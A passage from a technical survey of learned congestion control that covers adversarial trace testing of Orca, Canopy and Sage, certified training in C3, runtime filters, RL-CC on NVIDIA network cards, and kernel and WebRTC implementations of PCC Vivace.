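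In the first test, the adversary falsifies one input, the minimum RTT, by up to 5% or up to 50%. The conventional competitors are BBR and Vegas, which also depend on this measurement. In the second test, the adversary varies the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps and does not falsify the inputs. The competitors are Cubic, Vegas, Illinois and LP.

Chen and colleagues first scored the adversary on both lowering bandwidth use and raising delay. Under this score, Orca and Canopy mostly had more delay, while BBR and Vegas used less bandwidth but also had shorter queues. A sender can always shorten a queue by sending less, so it was unclear whether BBR and Vegas had failed or had only made a different trade-off between bandwidth and delay. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the score to measure how much bandwidth the controller left unused, and penalised the adversary whenever queueing delay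 was below the controller's normal level.

Canopy's bandwidth use fell by 3 percentage points with errors of up to 50% in the minimum RTT, compared with 8 for Orca, 11 for Vegas and 15 for BBR. With errors of up to 5%, only BBR lost more than one point. The table gives the results for the bandwidth test. Its last column shows the adversarial trace built against Cubic, one of six such traces.

| Controller | Bandwidth used, random traces | Bandwidth used, worst adversarial trace | Drop in points | Queueing delay on the trace built against Cubic |
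|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 95.6% | 83.5% | 12 | 72 ms |
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% | 7 | 79 ms |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 75.7% | 19 | 44 ms |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 80.3% | 18 | 46 ms |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 17 | 17 ms |
| LP | 85.6% | 56.0% | 30 | 33 ms |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned controllers are more robust. The table supports this for bandwidth use, although Illinois at its worst was only about 2 points behind Canopy. LP's result is the least informative because LP is designed to back off at early signs of delay, which the adversary produced. In AdvNet's comparisons, LP was one of the hardest algorithms to harm when only throughput counted, so the ranking depends heavily on the test.

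Canopy had the longest queueing delay on all six adversarial traces, and Orca's was longer than Cubic's on all six. CCLab's scoring doesn't count this against them, since delay above the normal level doesn't lower the adversary's score. CCLab's results therefore don't support the idea that learned controllers fail more than conventional ones, but the learned controllers do fail differently, keeping the link busier and letting the queue grow. A search for bad cases can't show how often either kind fails.

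On the trace built against Canopy, the learned controllers' windows changed at least six times as much from step to step as the conventional ones'. Chen and colleagues had first suspected that the learned controllers did better because they adjusted their windows more smoothly. Plots of Orca and Cubic suggest that Orca's large changes followed the available bandwidth closely, while Cubic's window followed it only loosely. This plausibly explains the learned controllers' advantage, but large, fast changes could also hurt other flows, which CCLab doesn't include.

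The fixed link delay is a bigger omission, although Chen and colleagues expect changes in delay to matter less than changes in bandwidth. In the Sussex experiment, Orca's rate collapsed when the base RTT jumped, and Orca is one of CCLab's two learned controllers.

The adversaries also didn't always find a controller's worst case. Orca did worst on the trace built against Illinois, and Cubic on the one built against Vegas. The drops in the table are therefore lower bounds on how far performance can fall under the permitted conditions.

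Chen and colleagues then continued Orca's training, using an adversarial trace one time in five. Its bandwidth use on the adversarial trace rose from 85% to 92%. On random traces, bandwidth use fell from 95.6% to 94.7% according to one of their tables and to 90.8% according to another. On the simulated traces, queueing delay rose from 14 to 21 milliseconds. When four in five training traces were adversarial, bandwidth use on random traces fell to 34%.

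### REGUARD: failures that another controller avoids

Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) present REGUARD in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*. It searches for the conditions under which a trained controller's performance falls furthest short of what was achievable. They call this shortfall regret, whereas regret in Vivace's proof is measured against the best fixed rate.

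Nobody can compute the best achievable performance on a changing network, so REGUARD uses the best of several conventional controllers instead. To test Sage, it runs Sage, BBR, Cubic and NewReno (a version of Reno) on four separate emulated links, whose bandwidth, loss and delay change identically and at the same moments. Each controller earns

0.60 · (delivery rate / capacity) + 0.25 · (base RTT / RTT) − 0.15 · loss

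summed over the run, with each of the three measurements limited to between 0 and 1. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the next link conditions and receives the gap between Sage and the best of the other three as its reward. If all four do badly, the gap is small and the agent gains nothing.

#### Why the gap is a lower bound

Suppose BBR averages 0.9 per step under some conditions and Sage averages 0.4. A perfect controller would do at least as well as BBR, so Sage's true gap under those conditions is at least 0.5. Its worst gap under all the permitted conditions is then at least 0.5 too. This holds however poor the search was. A theorem adds how far the true worst case can be from the one found:

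worst gap − true gap in the case found ≤ search error + reference error

The search error is how far the agent fell short of the largest gap it could have found with these three references. The reference error is how far the best of the three falls short of the best possible controller in the true worst case. Hè and colleagues don't know either error for Sage, so the theorem shows what would tighten the bound but not that the bound is tight.

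The certification theorem applies to expected scores, but an emulator gives noisy ones, so a search that keeps the worst result tends to pick results that are bad partly by chance. Ahmed and colleagues found that their worst traces usually looked less damaging when rerun, and they now reserve a tenth of each search for retesting. REGUARD also certifies only that a bad case exists, whereas certificates of the kind used in Canopy's training prove that a policy has some property for every input in a range.

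#### What the search found in Sage

On normal traces, Sage was on average 1.7% behind the best conventional controller. It was 40.7% behind under conditions picked at random from the whole permitted range, and 63.8% behind in the cases that REGUARD found.

Many of these cases arose because Sage cuts its window too far when bandwidth drops and then takes too long to enlarge it. In one run, the link fell from 150 Mbps to 5 Mbps, and Sage's window went from 261 packets to 11. It needed more than nine seconds to get back to half its former size, while BBR's window did so in 50 milliseconds. But BBR's quick recovery isn't obviously good behaviour, because its window reached 1,342 packets within 100 milliseconds, and a link still running at 5 Mbps would need about three seconds to deliver that many. The formula favours BBR in such cases because it gives throughput more weight than delay and loss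 combined.

#### From failures to rules

REGUARD leaves Sage's neural network unchanged and adds a set of rules that can adjust its output. To write them, it compares Sage's actions in the bad cases with those of the controller that did best, and labels each situation "back off", "push harder" or "abstain". A program then looks for simple combinations of Sage's 69 input measurements that predict the label. One rule applies when loss is unusually high, the RTT is in the lowest quarter of its normal range and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. When all the conditions of a "push harder" rule hold, REGUARD raises Sage's output by a small fixed step. When no rule applies, Sage acts as usual. The conventional controllers don't run during a live connection.

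The first set of rules removed 80% of the gap on bad cases held back for testing. Hè and colleagues then ran the search again on the protected controller, added the new failures to the old ones and relearned the rules. Over three such rounds, the average gap the search found fell from 63.8% to 15.3% and then to 3.8%, where it stayed. The rules also helped with failures found by other search methods and reduced the already small gap on normal traces by about a third. But retraining Sage on the bad cases made the gap on normal traces 9 to 16 times as large.

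Checking the rules increased the average time Sage needs to make a decision, which it must do every 10 milliseconds, from 4.1 milliseconds to about 5. The search requires a lot of computation, but it happens before deployment.

The greater risk is to other traffic. Hè and colleagues left fairness between flows to future work, and every rule they print for Sage is a "push harder" rule. High loss with a low RTT and a low delivery rate could mean that Sage's bandwidth had dropped and it had overreacted, or that it was sharing a very small buffer with several Cubic flows, because such a buffer overflows before it adds much delay. Pushing harder is right in the first case but takes bandwidth from the Cubic flows in the second. A protected Sage therefore needs new friendliness tests, even where the original passed.

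### Attacks and ordinary conditions

In the attack on PCC, an attacker chooses which packets to drop based on what the sender is doing at that moment. Ordinary losses aren't chosen this way, so the result matters for security but is weak evidence of how PCC behaves on a network without an attacker. CCLab's bandwidth test uses an adversary only to search for traces. Chen and colleagues assume no attacker and treat the traces as conditions that could arise naturally.

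It is doubtful that the more extreme traces would occur on real networks. To keep the traces realistic, Chen and colleagues limit the average change in bandwidth between steps to 48 Mbps. But bandwidths picked completely at random between 1 and 96 Mbps change by only about 32 Mbps per step on average, so the limit rules out little more than constant jumps between extremes. Hè and colleagues let the operator set the limits, so the result is only as realistic as the limits the operator chooses.

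Even when no adversary falsifies the minimum RTT, a lasting Cubic queue or a change of route can give a sender the wrong base RTT in ordinary use. On a 30-millisecond path, a queue that never falls below 15 milliseconds is enough for a 50% error. But these errors stay the same for a while, whereas CCLab's adversary can choose a new one at every step.

Of these findings, Sage's slow recovery seems the most likely to matter in practice. Mobile links often lose capacity suddenly, and the Sussex team, who picked conditions at random instead of searching for bad ones, also found that Sage used the least bandwidth when the path kept changing. The Linux bug needed fixing however rarely anyone would trigger it, because it is a plain mistake in widely used code. For most of the other cases, an operator would have to check recorded traffic to find out whether the conditions ever occur. Ahmed and colleagues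 therefore recommend adding adversarial tests to realistic ones, not replacing them.

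## Canopy: proving properties of a policy during training

Orca, whose trained policy adjusts Cubic's window, can fail without any adversary. Yang and colleagues ran it on hand-made traces with frequent changes in bandwidth. On one trace, it used most of the link, but not after they added random errors of at most 5% to the queueing delay that the policy receives. About 11 seconds into the run with noise, Orca kept a small window and left much of the link idle, even though the noisy readings still showed low delay. Without the noise, it received similar readings at that point but chose a larger window. Errors of this size are common, since congestion on the return path, delayed acknowledgements and coarse measurement can all cause them.

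The other failure occurred without noise. The policy kept cutting a window that Cubic was rightly enlarging, and Yang and colleagues warn that Orca may never leave such states. More training traces would help only partly, because no set of traces contains every combination of readings.

Canopy, first called C3, is meant to cover the readings that the traces miss. It extends Orca with a verifier, a program that checks the policy on a whole range of inputs at once. A successful check produces a certificate, a proof that the policy has a stated property for every input in that range.

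### What the verifier checks

A property consists of a precondition on the policy's recent inputs and a limit on what the policy may do when the precondition holds. Yang and colleagues trained one C3 controller on a performance property made of two rules, with queueing delay measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

- High-delay rule: if the delay was between 0.75 and 1 in each of the last k steps, the new window must not be larger than the previous one.
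- Low-delay rule: if the delay was between 0 and 0.25 in each of the last k steps, the new window must not be smaller than the previous one.

Canopy trains a separate controller on the robustness property that an error of up to 5% in the observed delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

The low-delay rule would have prevented the cuts that trapped Orca at a small window. The robustness property, which addresses the noise failure, is strict. Orca's window is 2^(2a) times Cubic's, where a is the policy's output and ranges from −1 to 1, so a 1% change in the window corresponds to a change of only about 0.007 in a.

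### Passing a range through a neural network

The verifier uses abstract interpretation, a long-established way of running a program on a description of many values at once. C3's description is a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each input. If a layer of the network multiplies its inputs by a matrix M, a box with centre c and half-widths e turns into a box with

centre M·c and half-widths |M|·e

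where |M| is M without its minus signs.

Consider a tiny policy with two inputs, the queueing delays x₁ and x₂ in the last two steps. To check the high-delay rule, the verifier lets both range from 0.75 to 1, so each has centre 0.875 and half-width 0.125. Suppose the first layer computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

The centres are 1.75 and 0, and both half-widths are 0.25, so h₁ is between 1.5 and 2, and h₂ is between −0.25 and 0.25. If the output layer computes a = 1.35 − h₁ + h₂, the lowest possible output is 1.35 − 2 − 0.25 = −0.9 and the highest is 1.35 − 1.5 + 0.25 = 0.1. With a previous window of 250 packets and a proposal of 250 from Cubic, the new window is between 72 and 287 packets. The check fails because 287 is more than 250.

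However, this policy does obey the rule. Substituting for h₁ and h₂ gives a = 1.35 − 2x₂, which is never above −0.15, so the new window is never above 203 packets. The box is too wide because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. It combined h₁ = 1.5 with h₂ = 0.25, but h₁ is 1.5 only when both delays are 0.75, and then h₂ is 0.

The computed range always contains every output the policy can produce, and usually some that it can't. A certificate is therefore valid, but a failed check doesn't prove that the policy breaks the rule.

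Cutting the input range into slices makes the check more precise. If the verifier handles x₁ from 0.75 to 0.875 and x₁ from 0.875 to 1 separately, the output is between −0.775 and −0.025 for both slices. The new window is then at most 241 packets, which proves the rule. Shapes more complicated than boxes could also represent how the values are related, but they take longer to compute, and C3 has to run the verifier at every training step.

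C3's real network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, with nonlinear functions applied to each neuron's output between the layers. These functions always increase, so the verifier only needs to apply them to the two ends of a range to get the range of outputs.

### Partial credit

Earlier verifiers for learned congestion controllers checked a policy only after training and returned a pass or a fail. If the policy failed, the designers had to train a new one, which could also fail. Adding the pass-or-fail result to the training reward would help little. Almost every policy would fail and receive the same zero, so the reward would not distinguish policies that nearly passed from those that failed badly.

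C3 instead measures how much of the output range is permitted:

D = size of the permitted part of the output range / size of the whole output range

In the example before slicing, the window could change by anything from −178 to +37 packets. The permitted part is 178 out of 215, so D is 0.83. After slicing, D is 1. For the performance property, C3 averages the scores for the two rules. The reward in training is

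(1 − λ) · Orca's own reward + λ · D, with λ = 0.25

D is a rough guide. If the whole range is forbidden, D is 0 however far off the policy is, so it is no more informative than a fail. D can also rise without any improvement in the worst case. If the policy in the example could cut the window by as many as 200 packets, D would rise to 0.84, but by the verifier's calculation the window could still grow by 37 packets.

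Yang and colleagues originally wanted the best-performing policy among those that provably have the property. That problem is too hard to solve directly, so they used the weighted sum, which trades performance off against the property. Training on it encourages the policy to have the property but doesn't guarantee that it will. This encouragement seems necessary, because when they trained Orca on its own reward alone, that reward rose while D fell, meaning that ordinary training was moving the policy away from the property.

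Compared with a λ of 0.25, values of 0.5 and 0.75 lowered delay by 32% and 42%, but also lowered bandwidth use by 8.2% and 10.1%. Using more slices slows training. C3 completed 6.2 training epochs per second with five slices and 3.4 with ten, compared with 29.6 for Orca. With a single slice, the certificates were so loose that 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times as high as with five. The deployed policy has the same structure as Orca's and doesn't need the verifier.

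### How much C3 could prove

*Canopy* keeps C3's central idea, a graded certificate inside the training loop, and reports the same general result, that the trained controllers are both adaptable and reliable in the worst case. The figures here come from the 2024 evaluation of C3 and may differ from those in the renamed version.

Yang and colleagues ran one flow at a time on 22 emulated traces, 18 of them synthetic and four recorded on commercial mobile networks. At every step, they divided the range of delays into 50 intervals and counted how many the verifier could certify.

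| Rule | Slices certified, Orca | Slices certified, C3 | Steps with all 50 slices certified, C3 | Comparison with Orca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: don't enlarge the window | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% | 2.2–3.6 times Orca's share |
| Low delay: don't reduce the window | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% | 1.8–6.5 times Orca's share |
| 5% delay error: change the window by at most 1% | – | Up to 68% (synthetic), up to 81% (mobile) | 44–70% | Orca's share is under 5% |

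C3 is clearly better than Orca by this measure, but it is far from always having the property. In a third to a half of steps, the verifier could not rule out that C3 would enlarge its window at some high delay. Some of these failures may be false alarms caused by boxes that are too wide, though using 50 slices should remove many such errors.

For the two delay rules, the share of slices that pass is close to the share of steps in which every slice passes, which suggests that when a step fails, most of its slices fail. Whether a rule holds probably depends less on the exact delay than on the policy's other inputs, such as throughput and loss.

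### Delay, bandwidth use and noise

The controller trained on the performance property kept queues shorter than Orca did. Its 95th-percentile delay was 7–38% lower with a buffer of one BDP and 29–78% lower with a buffer of five BDP. With the smaller buffer, it also used slightly more of the link (0.1% more on one group of traces and 5% more on the other) and lost 18–30% fewer packets. Both controllers had trained only on links with two-BDP buffers, so the improvement probably comes from the high-delay rule, which stops window growth before a small buffer overflows.

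With the larger buffer, C3 used 7.5% less bandwidth than Orca on the mobile traces. The low-delay rule applies only once the queue has nearly drained, so C3 can wait too long to speed up after a mobile link's capacity jumps.

C3 fell between two conventional controllers, Cubic and Vegas. Its 95th-percentile delay was 13–47% below Cubic's with the small buffer and 57–84% below with the large one, as expected given that Cubic fills buffers. It used 2 to 7 percentage points more of the link than Vegas. In three of the four groups of tests, it had 12–37% less delay than BBR and used 92–98% as much bandwidth. On these figures, an operator who cares mainly about throughput would have little reason to prefer C3 to BBR.

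The robustness results are stronger. Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the delay readings of Orca and of the C3 controller trained on the robustness property. Orca's bandwidth use fell by up to 18%, and C3's by at most 2%. In a later test by Chen and colleagues, Canopy's bandwidth use also fell less than Orca's when an adversary falsified the minimum RTT. But the 2024 evaluation used different policies for robustness and low delay, and no test covers a single policy with both properties.

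### What a certificate leaves out

C3's verifier varies only the queueing delay. It fixes throughput, loss and the other inputs at the values the sender has just measured, along with Cubic's proposal and the previous window. A certificate therefore covers every delay in the range, but only while the other inputs keep those values. A different loss rate requires a new certificate, and the table above shows how often new certificates fail.

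The rules are also weak. The high-delay rule forbids increasing the window but doesn't require reducing it. Suppose a flow has a window of 250 packets on a 100 Mbps path with a 30-millisecond RTT, and the link suddenly drops to 10 Mbps. The BDP is now 25 packets, so 225 packets sit in the queue and the RTT rises to 300 milliseconds. A policy that keeps its window at 250 packets obeys the rule, but the queue never drains. This might explain why Canopy had the longest queueing delay on all six adversarial traces in Chen and colleagues' tests. Neither rule applies when the delay is between 0.25 and 0.75, or when it has moved in or out of a range during the last k steps.

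The robustness property covers errors of 5%, or half a millisecond when the queueing delay is 10 milliseconds. WiFi and batched acknowledgements can add tens of milliseconds, so the property does not protect against the jitter in the starvation theorem.

Each certificate also covers only a single decision. It can't prove that a flow will recover within a second after a drop in bandwidth, because that depends on how the network responds to each window the policy chooses. Even certified errors could build up. If every step started from the previous window, 100 errors of 1% in the same direction would multiply the window by 2.7. Yang and colleagues say that proving properties over time would require a model of the network, which generally involves strong assumptions. Hè and colleagues think such proofs are intractable in practice for Sage, since they would have to cover the neural network, the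 Linux kernel's packet spacing, the queue and a changing link over hundreds of round trips.

None of the properties in C3 involves other flows. The two delay rules constrain only whether a window grows or shrinks, but fairness depends on how much it changes. A policy that halves the window at high delay obeys both rules whether it doubles the window at low delay or adds ten packets to it. Flows move towards equal shares only if they add packets, but a certificate that the rules hold doesn't show which of the two policies is in use.

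The rules could even harm a flow that competes with Cubic. If Cubic keeps a link's queue nearly full, a flow that joins the link must not enlarge its window while the delay counts as high, so a perfect certificate would guarantee that the window stays small. A very small buffer could cause the opposite problem, because if it overflows while the delay still counts as low, the low-delay rule requires the policy to cancel the cut that Cubic makes after a loss. Yang and colleagues could add rules about loss, since their method accepts any property that links recent inputs to an action, but they tested no such rules and ran no experiments with competing flows.

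### Checking each action at run time

A few lines of code in the sender would be a simpler way to enforce C3's two delay rules than training. Whenever the delay has been high for k steps, the sender would use the smaller of the new window and the previous one. A similar check would enforce the low-delay rule. Both rules would then hold at every step, whatever window the policy proposed.

Such a filter doesn't improve the policy, which might keep proposing bad windows and rely on the filter to correct them. Training with certificates can change the policy's behaviour more widely, as the drop in lost packets suggests. But Yang and colleagues compared C3 only with plain Orca and conventional controllers, so it is unclear how much of C3's advantage Orca with a filter would have shared. The case for training is stronger for the robustness property, because a sender never sees the reading without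 noise and so can't check at run time whether noise has changed its decision.

REGUARD's rules also act at run time, but they only nudge Sage's output in situations that resemble known failures, and they guarantee nothing about the result. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, propose a filter with a guarantee. It can run on a sending machine, a gateway or a switch, and it controls how much data each queue may send. On a sending machine or gateway, this often means capping or pacing the rate of each class of traffic. At each tick, which lasts a millisecond in their timing tests, a controller of any kind proposes how to divide the link. The filter then finds the closest division that satisfies a list of constraints. The main one, for each queue, is

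current queue + most data that could arrive − data removed ≤ queue limit

A 100 Mbps link can send 12.5 KB in a millisecond. Suppose one queue holds 40 KB, has a limit of 50 KB and could receive another 15 KB. The filter must remove at least 5 KB from it. If a learned controller gives that queue nothing and a second queue all 12.5 KB, the filter changes the division to 5 KB and 7.5 KB. If the second queue needs at least 10 KB, the link falls 2.5 KB short. Unless the filter is allowed to drop that 2.5 KB, it reports that the constraints are infeasible, records the shortfall and applies the division that comes closest to meeting them. Other constraints can reserve a minimum share for a queue, or force a queue to shrink once it passes a threshold.

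The guarantee holds only if no more data arrives than the operator declared, the filter does not underestimate the queue, and the device delivers at least an assumed fraction of the service the filter requests. If the filter detects that it lacks necessary information or that more data arrived than declared, it records this and withdraws the guarantee.

In Bilal and colleagues' tests, the filter made little difference to a sensible controller or a random one. With a controller designed to starve a queue, it greatly reduced the longest delays and restored throughput. The check took an average of 37 microseconds for 128 queues and 335 for 512, excluding the time the controller took to produce its proposal. The tests ran in a Python simulation, and nobody has yet measured how closely a real Linux or hardware scheduler would follow the filter's requests.

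The filter could run on a sending machine and cap the rate that a learned controller proposes, but its guarantee requires reliable limits on the queue, the arriving traffic and the link's capacity. A sender has to infer the bottleneck's state from acknowledgements, and most of the packets queued there may come from other senders, whereas a router can measure its own queues and has an approximate figure for its link's capacity. If routers ran the filter with a minimum share for each flow, they could protect Cubic flows from an aggressive learned controller without anyone having to prove anything about its policy. As with fair queueing, though, network operators would have to install the filter at the bottleneck.

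## Running a learned controller at network speed

Bilal and colleagues' filter takes 37 microseconds to check 128 queues. That is negligible on an Internet path with a 30-millisecond RTT. Inside a data centre, where the RTT can be about 10 microseconds, the check takes almost four round trips.

Most learned controllers take longer than that, and the total computation grows with the number of connections. Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds and needs about 4.1 milliseconds to compute it. A dedicated processor core could therefore serve two connections, and a server with 1,000 connections would need 500 cores unless it computed many decisions together. Aurora's much smaller neural network needs only about 1,500 multiplications per decision, which is little work for an ordinary processor.

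For small policies, the harder problem is that most TCP senders run inside the operating system's kernel. *Restructuring Endpoint Congestion Control* argues that learning methods such as Remy and PCC are difficult, if not impossible, to build there, because kernels lack the mathematical libraries they need. Even Cubic's cube root is awkward to compute in the kernel. An ordinary program would call a standard function, but the Linux version looks up a rough value in a table and then refines it. Network cards offer even less mathematical support than kernels do.

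### Fitting a policy into a network card

Many data centres use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which network cards move data between two machines' memories without involving their main processors. The cards therefore also have to handle congestion control. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, the 2021 study in which two Aurora flows never settled, also introduced a policy called RL-CC and tested it in simulation. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues put a version of RL-CC on a real network card, NVIDIA's ConnectX-6Dx, in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* (2022).

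RL-CC controls each flow separately, using only that flow's RTT and its own past rates and actions. The reward is

−(target − max(RTT / base RTT − β, 0) · √rate)²

with target = 0.064 and β = 1.5. The highest possible reward is zero. If we measure rates as fractions of the link's speed, n equal flows reach it when the RTT is β + target · √n times the base RTT. This is about 2.0 times for 64 flows and 4.4 times for 2,048. In simulation, latency rose from 12 to 27 microseconds between those two cases, which is close to the predicted ratio.

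Flows that share a queue and have the same base RTT measure the same RTT, so they can all earn the full reward only if they send at equal rates. Above the tolerance β, the reward implies the same contract as Swift's, in which the rate is proportional to 1/delay². The designers therefore fixed the contract before training, as Agarwal, Arun and Seshan later recommended.

The policy multiplies the current rate by a factor. Fuhrer and colleagues fed it artificial readings to see which factors it had learned:

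| Previous state | Now underused | Now on target | Now congested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underused | 1.05 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| On target | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Congested | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.94 |

RL-CC cuts its rate most when congestion first appears, and less if congestion continues. When an underused link reaches its target, the policy cuts its rate by 8%, apparently because the other flows have also been speeding up and the queue is about to grow. DCQCN, a hand-designed controller common in data centres, instead makes larger cuts as congestion warnings continue.

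Fuhrer and colleagues say this challenges the belief that fair sharing requires additive increases. But Chiu and Jain's argument doesn't apply here, because they assumed that all senders receive the same signal. Suppose two flows have 70% and 30% of a link, and the RTT is 1.59 times the base RTT. The controller compares a different value with 0.064 for each flow: 0.09 × √0.7 = 0.075 for the larger and 0.09 × √0.3 = 0.049 for the smaller. It treats a value above 0.064 as congestion and a value below it as spare capacity, so the larger flow slows down and the smaller one speeds up.

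### From 450 microseconds to 0.9

The team allowed about 2 microseconds for each decision, from receiving an RTT measurement to changing the rate. DCQCN and Swift both meet this limit. The original RL-CC network had 2,753 parameters, but the network card has only hundreds of bytes of memory for them, and its processors can't do floating-point arithmetic.

Fuhrer and colleagues first shrank the network, converted its numbers to integers and replaced its nonlinear functions with lookup tables. A decision still took 450 microseconds, during which a 100 Gbps link can carry 5.6 MB. Much of that time was spent running an LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one step to the next. The team replaced the LSTM with a simpler network that receives a short history of readings, cutting the time to 17 microseconds.

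The last step was distillation, which means training a simple model to copy a complex one. The simple model was a set of decision trees, each of which applies yes/no tests to the readings and outputs a number. The team recorded the trained network's inputs and outputs, fitted one tree to them, and then fitted each further tree to the remaining errors. The action is the sum of the trees' outputs. A single small tree had performed badly, but up to ten trees, each at most four tests deep, worked well. One decision therefore needs at most 40 comparisons, and it takes 0.9 microseconds.

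The team then compared the three versions on seven cards, with several machines sending to one:

| Version | Decision time | Goodput, 16 flows | Goodput, 64 flows | Goodput, 128 flows | Packets lost per flow, 64 flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 450 µs | 91% | 33% | 40% | 60,000 |
| Simpler network | 17 µs | 91% | 31% | 39% | 60,000 |
| Decision trees | 0.9 µs | 86% | 86% | 85% | 1.6 |

The neural networks did slightly better with 16 flows and collapsed with more. In a simulation that gave both versions a 2-microsecond delay, the trees and the simpler network performed almost identically, so the networks collapsed because they were slow, not because they made worse decisions. Cutting the decision time from 450 to 17 microseconds did not improve performance in these tests. The team's reported 500-fold speed-up includes both that cut and the switch to trees, which accounts for a factor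 of about 19.

The trees are also much easier to inspect than a neural network. Ten trees of this depth have at most 160 leaves, slightly fewer than the number of rules in Remy's tables.

### RL-CC against DCQCN and Swift

The main tests ran on 64 machines connected by 100 Gbps links and two levels of switches. RL-CC had trained only on a simulated network with a single switch. DCQCN slows down when switches mark packets to signal a queue, and Swift responds to delay.

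When many machines sent to one, DCQCN had slightly higher goodput than RL-CC but far more delay. When every machine sent to every other, RL-CC beat DCQCN on both measures. RL-CC never lost more packets than the others. In the largest many-to-one test, it lost 2.8 packets per flow on average, compared with 9.1 for Swift and 25.7 for DCQCN. In a smaller test on seven machines, a burst of short flows joined a few long ones. RL-CC made room for the short flows faster than either competitor and gave the long flows their bandwidth back sooner.

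RL-CC's only clear loss was with 32-byte messages, in a test of how long groups of machines take to exchange messages. It was fastest at every other message size. Fuhrer and colleagues think that at 32 bytes it reacted too quickly and slowed down unnecessarily.

The comparison with DCQCN is stronger than the one with Swift, because the team used DCQCN's official version but had to write its own version of Swift. It could not test HPCC, which relies on detailed reports from switches, because its switches did not support it. The team also reports good fairness, but its tables cover only goodput, delay and loss.

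### Why one owner makes deployment easier

An operator that owns every machine on a network can give them all the same controller. Learned flows then don't have to compete with someone else's Cubic flows, the situation that caused the worst results on emulated Internet paths. The operator can also see the effect on all its applications and turn the controller off if any of them perform worse, which no single organisation can do on the Internet.

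Owning the network also improves the measurements. RL-CC needs the base RTT, which the operator can measure while the network is empty but Internet senders can only estimate.

Large companies already use this freedom. Kashyap (2025) lists data-centre designs including Amazon's SRD, Alibaba's HPCC and Google's Falcon. ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, notes that customers who rent capacity have much less freedom to use custom protocols than operators who own it.

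Fairness still matters on such a network because different applications and customers share its links. If operators replaced DCQCN gradually, old and new controllers would also share links for a time, and Fuhrer and colleagues did not test RL-CC in that situation.

It is unclear whether RL-CC ever reached customers. According to NVIDIA's 2022 blog post *The Data Center’s Traffic Cop*, the team wanted to present the trees in a form operators could adopt immediately. NVIDIA's *Networking Infrastructure* describes the congestion control in Spectrum-X, the company's Ethernet system for AI data centres, as "telemetry-driven". Slides from Hot Chips 2025, a processor design conference, list built-in congestion control and a programmable data path among the features of the newer ConnectX-8 card. Either description could fit a learned policy or hand-written rules.

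*Toward Host-Pluggable Congestion Control for RDMA/IP Datacenter Transports*, a July 2026 talk by Kashyap, proposes avoiding the card's limits by running the control software on the host machine instead. The software would send probe packets to measure each path's RTT, then update all the connections on that path together. A learned policy could then use a full processor and make one decision for many connections, but it would probably react more slowly than one on the card because it would depend on periodic probes.

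### Vivace in the Linux kernel

The first version of PCC and the version of Vivace that its designers released in 2018 both ran as ordinary programs on top of UDT, a protocol for moving large files. An ordinary program can use any mathematical library, but other applications can't use its congestion control unless their developers switch to UDT. In slides for the IETF that same year, the designers listed kernel and QUIC versions among their current projects.

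PCCproject's *PCC-Kernel* implements PCC as a Linux kernel module, with separate branches for Allegro and Vivace. Once an administrator loads the module, an application can select PCC for a single TCP connection with one line of code.

The module relies on pacing, the even spacing of packets, because PCC has to hold a chosen rate for a whole monitor interval. If the sender released packets in bursts, it would measure the effect of the bursts rather than of the chosen rate. Linux had no suitable pacing mechanism until 2016, when Google added one for BBR, a hand-designed competitor to PCC. Google's engineers improved it with internal timers in 2017.

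Arithmetic is another difficulty, because kernel code normally works in whole numbers and Vivace's reward for speed is x^0.9, where x is the sending rate. A sender at 5 Mbps tries 5.25 and 4.75 Mbps, for which the rewards are 4.45 and 4.06. Both round to 4, which removes the difference that would make the sender speed up. A programmer can avoid this by multiplying every value by a large constant, but must then make sure the results don't overflow.

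Nathan Jay, who also led the work on Aurora, presented the Vivace module at Netdev, a Linux networking conference. According to Jamal's announcement, the talk was to cover the difficulties of building the module, first comparisons with BBR and other kernel controllers, and trials of several utility functions. The public code looks like a research prototype. It has three commits and no official releases, and its developers tested it on Linux 4.15, released in 2018. Compira Labs later built kernel and QUIC versions for production.

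### PCC code in WebRTC

The source code of WebRTC, the open-source software that browsers use for video calls, includes a version of Vivace with several changes for video. In WebRTC (2018), a monitor interval lasts as long as it takes to send 20 packets, with a minimum of 50 milliseconds, whereas the original interval is one RTT. At the starting rate of 300 kbps (kilobits per second), 20 packets of 1,200 bytes take 0.64 seconds, so a pair of trials takes about 1.3 seconds. The trials are 5% above and below the current rate, as in the original, but when that rate is under 80 kbps they are fixed at 4 kbps above and below it. At 20 kbps, for example, the sender tries 16 and 24 kbps, which are 20% below and above the current rate.

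Parts of the code are unfinished. The controller always reports a loss rate of zero along with its target rate, and a programmer left a note in the code to add the correct estimate. It also does nothing when the network route changes, such as when a phone moves from WiFi to a mobile network. The start-up phase multiplies the rate by 1.5 each interval, although it should double the rate according to WebRTC's own description of the code.

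There is no sign that browsers use WebRTC's PCC code. Firefox's copy of the WebRTC source includes build instructions for PCC, but Debian's *moz.build*, which lists the WebRTC components that go into Firefox 140.5, omits it. The list does include GoogCC, Google's hand-designed controller for video calls. WebRTC once contained a version of BBR too, which the developers removed because it performed badly for video calls. According to WebRTC's *Cleanup*, the note on that removal, BBR was "never used in production", so code can stay in the project for some time without anyone relying on it.

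### A language model in the control loop

Language models are much slower than any of the policies above, but *CCA Reimagined* (Qin, Wang and Shangguan, 2026) uses one to set the congestion window directly. In the ns-3 network simulator, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, receives a page of instructions with recent windows, RTTs and throughputs, and outputs a new window.

In the first design, NewReno runs the connection and calls the model only when the RTT passes a threshold, at most once every two seconds. The second design calls the model after every 800 acknowledgements and also lets it respond to packet loss. On the 10 Mbps test link, 800 acknowledgements take about a second, or roughly 11 round trips.

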